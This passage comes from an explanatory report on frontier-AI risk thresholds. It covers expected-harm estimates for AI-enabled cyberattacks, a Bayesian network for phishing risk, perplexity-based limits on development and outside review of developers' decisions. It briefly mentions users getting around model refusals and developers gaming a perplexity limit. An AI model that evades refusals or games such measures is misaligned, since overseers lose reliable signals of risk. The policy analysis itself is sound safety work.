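Anterola and colleagues start from harm instead of capability, using the expected-harm calculation described earlier. They apply it most fully to cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that total among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each.

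For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, causing another $12 billion in damage. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries.

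The ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API, the interface that customers' software connects to. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this total for who has access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
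| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage at which SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic. To bring the damage below that amount, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of what a public API gives them.

This method makes a borderline model much less of a problem. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the estimate would be $49.9 billion, and safeguards would have to cut access to 2.0%. A developer unsure which kind of model it had could aim for 1.5% and be only slightly too strict.

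The method's main weakness is that it can't show how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous, because even a model that fails every attempt exceeds the reference figure fifty times over. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime, and that share depends on how Anterola and colleagues chose to divide the $500 billion. They acknowledge this and don't use the dollar figures to justify the threshold they propose.

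That threshold is whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, which no model did before 2026. They require a statistical lower bound on the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But the bound they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after a single success, so one run can still decide it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. They also propose separate, higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

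The figures for who can get access rest only on the researchers' judgement. Replacing them would require audits of how often identity checks admit impostors, how often users get around the AI model's refusals, and how well the developer protects the weights. The 60% success rate is also doubtful. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% by multiplying expert estimates for each stage of the attack. Using that figure would reduce the estimated added harm from break-ins and data theft at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The risk model also leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders.

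Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set such a threshold in biology. Analysts can check estimates about cybercrime against recorded attacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. No single existing biology test covers the whole process, has support from several independent groups, and still leaves room for models to improve. The paper does describe how a future threshold might work. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each of the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the results showed at least a doubling in the chance of success, which means at least a 10% probability of such an increase. Applying this cut-off to the combined results, rather than at each stage, also avoids compounding caution. Nobody has published the expert estimates this method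 needs.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, criticizes current thresholds for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. It proposes estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node with a probability for each of its possible states. Arrows between the nodes show which quantities affect which others. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

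The paper's example is phishing, with nodes for how well AI writes, how good email filters are and whether an employee opens a malicious message. It does not fill in all the numbers, but a small version shows how the method works. Heiding and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, found that people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system and 12% of ordinary phishing messages. Suppose a filter lets through 30% of the convincing messages and 10% of the ordinary ones, and there is a 50% chance that a given attacker's AI can write convincing ones. The chance that an attack succeeds is then

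0.5 × 0.30 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 8.7%.

If a new evaluation raises the chance of convincing messages to 80%, the chance of a successful attack rises to 13.2%. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of phishing messages. A filter that good would lower the chance of a successful attack to about 1.4%, so in this example better filters matter more than the doubt about the attacker's AI. The network also works in reverse, from outcome to cause. Under the original numbers, if an attack has succeeded, there is a 93% chance that the message was convincing.

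When data are scarce, experts can estimate probabilities, and analysts can treat each estimate as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks filters miss 30% of convincing messages, and the analysts count that as 20 observations, 6 of them misses. If they then test 100 messages and the filter misses 50, the combined estimate is (6 + 50) / 120, or about 47%.

The white paper gives no overall figure for cyber risk. Data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and analysts have no record of past threshold crossings to check a network against. They would also have to keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods.

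Even a complete network would leave the final decision open. The paper suggests that the network could end in a node with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". This would give the developer a probability for each level, but the developer would still need a loss table to choose safeguards. The paper notes that somebody has to specify which probabilities trigger which actions, and that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable because this isn't a statistical question.

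### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on dangerous-capability tests. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it always gave the right token a 25% chance, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank models identically.

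Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's case for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people's intelligence. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time, which Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, considers a fancy way of saying there are none.

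Under Pachocki's version, developers would agree not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This is an advantage when tests are inconclusive, because the limit would apply without anyone having to determine whether a particular model was dangerous. But it could be just as hard to determine whether developers had reached the milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Developers could also game it. And a limit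 on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

A Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports figures for four OpenAI models from Anthropic's reply. The capability index combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
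|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a limit, or perhaps 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

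Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting perplexity would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They note that a developer could game the limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. They also list weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including the difficulty of comparing companies' figures and the lack of a connection to evaluations that developers can act on.

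This last weakness applies to any continuous scale. Suppose models became dangerous at 145 on the capability index. Of the three models with a loss of about 0.90, only o3 is above that. An evaluator who knew that a new model's loss was 0.90, and had only these three for comparison, would put the chance that it was dangerous at about one in three. Measuring the loss more precisely would not help, because the doubt is about how dangerous a model with a given loss is. The capability index has the same problem, since it measures general ability and not help with weapons.

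Anterola and colleagues set their threshold for automated AI research at five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. They treat this as equivalent to Anthropic's threshold because it produces as much extra progress as doubling the rate for a year. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on the index than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, which is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of progress. That would be more than a doubling if it lasted a year, but it is well short of five times. The measurement is fairly precise, but whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which threshold a developer uses and how long the acceleration lasts.

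Continuous measures are more useful for deciding when to look closely at a model. A sudden fall in loss, like crossing an alert threshold, could prompt a full evaluation before the next scheduled one.

### Moving the decision outside the company

Somebody has to choose the cut-offs in all these designs, and at present it is usually the developer. In an earlier example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm had a cut-off of 50%, while the public's was 5%. An outside reviewer who used the public's cut-off could make better decisions than the developer even if quite badly informed. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold. The developer would round down, making the expected loss 2 units higher than if it rounded up. A reviewer whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of two would put the chance between 7.5% and 30%, and so would always round up.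 The reviewer would make mistakes mainly with models near the cut-off, where mistakes matter less. If the reviewer overestimated a 4% chance as 8% and rounded up, the expected loss would be 0.2 units higher than if they had rounded down.

A reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for blocked research, may too often classify unclear cases as over the threshold. Reviewers who depend on the developer for future work may too often put them below it. Reviewers also need enough access and time. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report.

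Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that reviewers examine how well decision-makers understand their decisions, in addition to examining test results. They worry that developers who are under time pressure and use AI to write their documents may produce a coherent safety case that no person really understands. Under their proposal, decision-makers would write down why the evidence is sufficient, which simplifications it relies on and what they don't understand. An auditor could then ask them to explain the argument, challenge it, and predict what would change it. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument about extinction from AI, but have not yet tested whether such questions reveal how well someone understands a decision.

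Fixed rules leave less room for self-interest, because a company would have to follow them even if it thought the danger was imaginary. Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten tries, and OpenAI classified it as High. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no cybersecurity threshold. A shared rule would have required stronger safeguards for both.

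People would probably learn little about the newest models from the same rule. GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed all 12 tests on a harder simulated network, so every leading model would now cross a threshold of one success on the old network. Whoever sets a fixed rule has to keep updating it, and needs some discretion to do so. It would help to publish each change before testing the models it applies to.

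A fixed rule could reasonably set the default, with an outside reviewer approving any exception. A developer that wanted to treat a model as below the threshold after an inconclusive test would then have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the release. The developer could still choose among safeguards that achieve the required protection, since it knows its own products best.

No existing body can enforce a shared threshold of this kind. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. OpenAI has called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, into federal law. That alone would extend the rules nationwide but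 leave each developer to judge its own borderline models.
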